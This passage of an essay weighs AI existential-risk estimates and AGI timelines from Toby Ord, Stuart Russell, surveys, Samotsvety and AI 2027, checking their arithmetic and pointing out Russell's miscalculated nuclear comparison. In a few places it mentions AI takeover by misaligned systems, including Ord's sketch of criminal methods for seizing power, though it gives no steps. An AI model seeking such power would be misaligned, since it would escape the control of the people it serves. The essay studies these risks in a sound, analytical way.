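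A more sweeping objection is that nobody should use such numbers at all. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that evidence about existential risks may arrive too late, but points out that governments have to choose among threats and give little attention to some, such as alien invasions. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits, but there are no past AGIs to count, so an estimate like Ord's is a personal judgement. Ord might agree with that, but a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on it, and will be relying on an unstated guess.

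Ord argues in the book that a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 100 isn't so far from his own 1 in 10, because it doesn't take much evidence to move from one figure to the other, and either would make AI a global priority. Moving from 10% to 1% would take evidence about 11 times as likely if the danger were unreal as if it were real. Two clean repeats of the test described earlier, in which a repaired fault does not return in a more capable model, would be enough, lowering 10% to about 0.9%. So Ord is right about the arithmetic, though nobody has collected that evidence yet.

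Garfinkel doubted that a dangerous system would arrive without people first getting practice, and he put the risk between 0.1% and 1%. He still thought this was more than enough to justify a lot of work, which supports Ord's point about priorities.

### "Decades, not years"

Ord argued in 2020 that sceptics and people who urged caution about AGI disagreed less than they seemed to. Sceptics said AGI was probably decades away, and he wrote that those urging caution agreed that the time frame was "decades, not years". He thought the real question was whether a threat that far off should concern anyone now.

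This was never quite true of the cautious side. Ord names Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, among those who had warned of the danger, and in 2011 Legg had given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Ord's own survey gave a 10% chance by 2025, five years after the book came out, and a few pages earlier he had called AGI "plausible within a decade". The shortened version in Nautilus keeps the 2061 date but leaves out the 10% chance by 2025, which makes AGI sound further off. But Ord also quoted DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis on preparing for "the decades to come".

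Russell was warier of giving dates, and had reason to be. In *Human Compatible* he recalls an off-the-record session at Davos in 2015 where he said that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. Within two hours the *Daily Telegraph* had reported the remark, with pictures of Terminator robots. He mentions an estimate of "say, eighty years" in passing and calls it more conservative than most researchers' estimates, but his argument doesn't depend on that figure.

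Russell prefers to tell the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction that day. Russell concludes that it would be prudent to assume that AI could also advance quickly. The story shows that a confident dismissal can be overturned within a day, but it is little evidence of how often that happens, since most ideas that experts call impossible stay impossible.

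Instead of a date, Russell lists what he thought was missing:

- understanding language, together with common sense about the world;
- cumulative learning, in which a machine builds on earlier concepts and theories as scientists do;
- discovering actions, which means inventing the large steps, such as "book a flight", that make long plans manageable;
- managing mental activity, or choosing which of many possible lines of thought to pursue.

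The first has largely arrived, much sooner than an eighty-year estimate would suggest. Agents that work on a programming task for hours must have some ability in the third and fourth. Progress on the second is the most doubtful.

Ord made a similar distinction in July 2026, in the interview published by Wiblin (2026). He was impressed that AI had disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. But he doubted that AI could tell which questions were worth asking, or create a new field of mathematics as Claude Shannon did with information theory.

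### Forecasts since the books

Most forecasts since 2020 give dates well before the survey's 2061. In 2022 Future Matters reported that Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Many readers took the title as a prediction, so in November Kokotajlo and his coauthors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

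Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and smaller chances to every year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the total by the end of 2028 is only 45%, so the median is later. Under this forecast there is an 80% chance that 2027 is not the year, so a miss in 2027 would not mean the forecaster had made a mistake.

Ord told Wiblin that his own median forecast for transformative AI was 2038. He uses the term for systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of science and technology. He couldn't rule out Kokotajlo's nine months, or even that such systems already existed in secret, though he thought both unlikely.

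| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | AI better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2061 |
| 2016 survey | AI better and cheaper at every occupation | 50% by 2138 |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | AGI | 32% within 20 years |
| 2023 survey | AI better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| 2023 survey | AI better and cheaper at every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AGI | most likely year 2027, median somewhat later |
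| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038 |

The forecasts have different targets, so a reader can't average them. Ord's median is 12 years away, so it's hard to say that cautious people still agree on "decades, not years".

Ord also gives a reason why the world might change more slowly than AI does. He compares a superintelligence trained in a data centre to a brilliant new graduate. It could be the best applicant for any entry-level job and still be unfit to run Apple, because it wouldn't know the company or have earned anybody's trust. He thought that reaching senior level might take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This could delay AI's transformation of the economy, but it is less reassuring about a seizure of power, since the criminal methods in Ord's 2020 sketch don't require long management experience.

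### Has the 1 in 10 moved?

Ord said in 2024 that none of his figures had changed much. But he had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten, so an underlying estimate could still have changed a lot, since 20%, for example, rounds to 1 in 10.

His 2026 timeline suggests that his estimates have changed, since a median of 2038 implies a chance of AGI by 2120 well above one in two. If that chance is 95% and catastrophe still has a 1 in 5 chance once AGI arrives, the total risk is 19%. For the total to stay at 10%, the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives must have dropped to roughly 1 in 10. He might have good reasons for lowering it, such as that models are trained on most of what people have written about right and wrong, and that people can still read the models' reasoning. But his 2024 talk did not divide the total into its two steps again, so a reader can't tell which of them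 has changed.

In the 2025 interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he said that the case for AI risk was "certainly less speculative now". He also said that people should respect the able researchers who think it is overblown, and that progress might stall if the systems lack some ingredient of intelligence.

The Samotsvety forecasters gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, almost twice Ord's 1 in 5, and a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. They had good records on questions resolved within months or years, but nobody has a record on questions like these.

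The years since 2020 can't settle who is right. If the 1 in 10 risk is spread evenly over the century, the chance of a catastrophe in the first six years was only about 0.6%, so the absence of one so far is almost no evidence either way.

The highest figures come from Russell, who still doesn't offer an estimate of his own. According to Mint, he said in New Delhi in February 2026 that some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, and that engineers at leading laboratories had told him it was 60 or 70%. The second claim is hearsay, and he didn't say who the engineers were, how many he had asked or what period they had in mind. Engineers frightened by their work may also be more likely to confide in him. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, on the same panel, didn't expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

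Russell compared these figures with the limit for nuclear power plants in Europe, which he said was a failure risk below 1 in 10 million a year. He said the AI industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That can't be right, since even a certain catastrophe is only 10 million times as likely as a 1 in 10 million chance. He was also comparing a yearly limit for nuclear plants with AI estimates that had no stated period.

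Even estimates much lower than the engineers' can exceed the nuclear limit. The critic who multiplied four steps got 1 in 2,000 for the century, which is about 1 in 200,000 a year, or 50 times the limit. But to apply that limit to AI, a regulator would need a way to show that a system meets it. Nuclear engineers can test valves and pumps and work out how often they fail together, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for an AI system.
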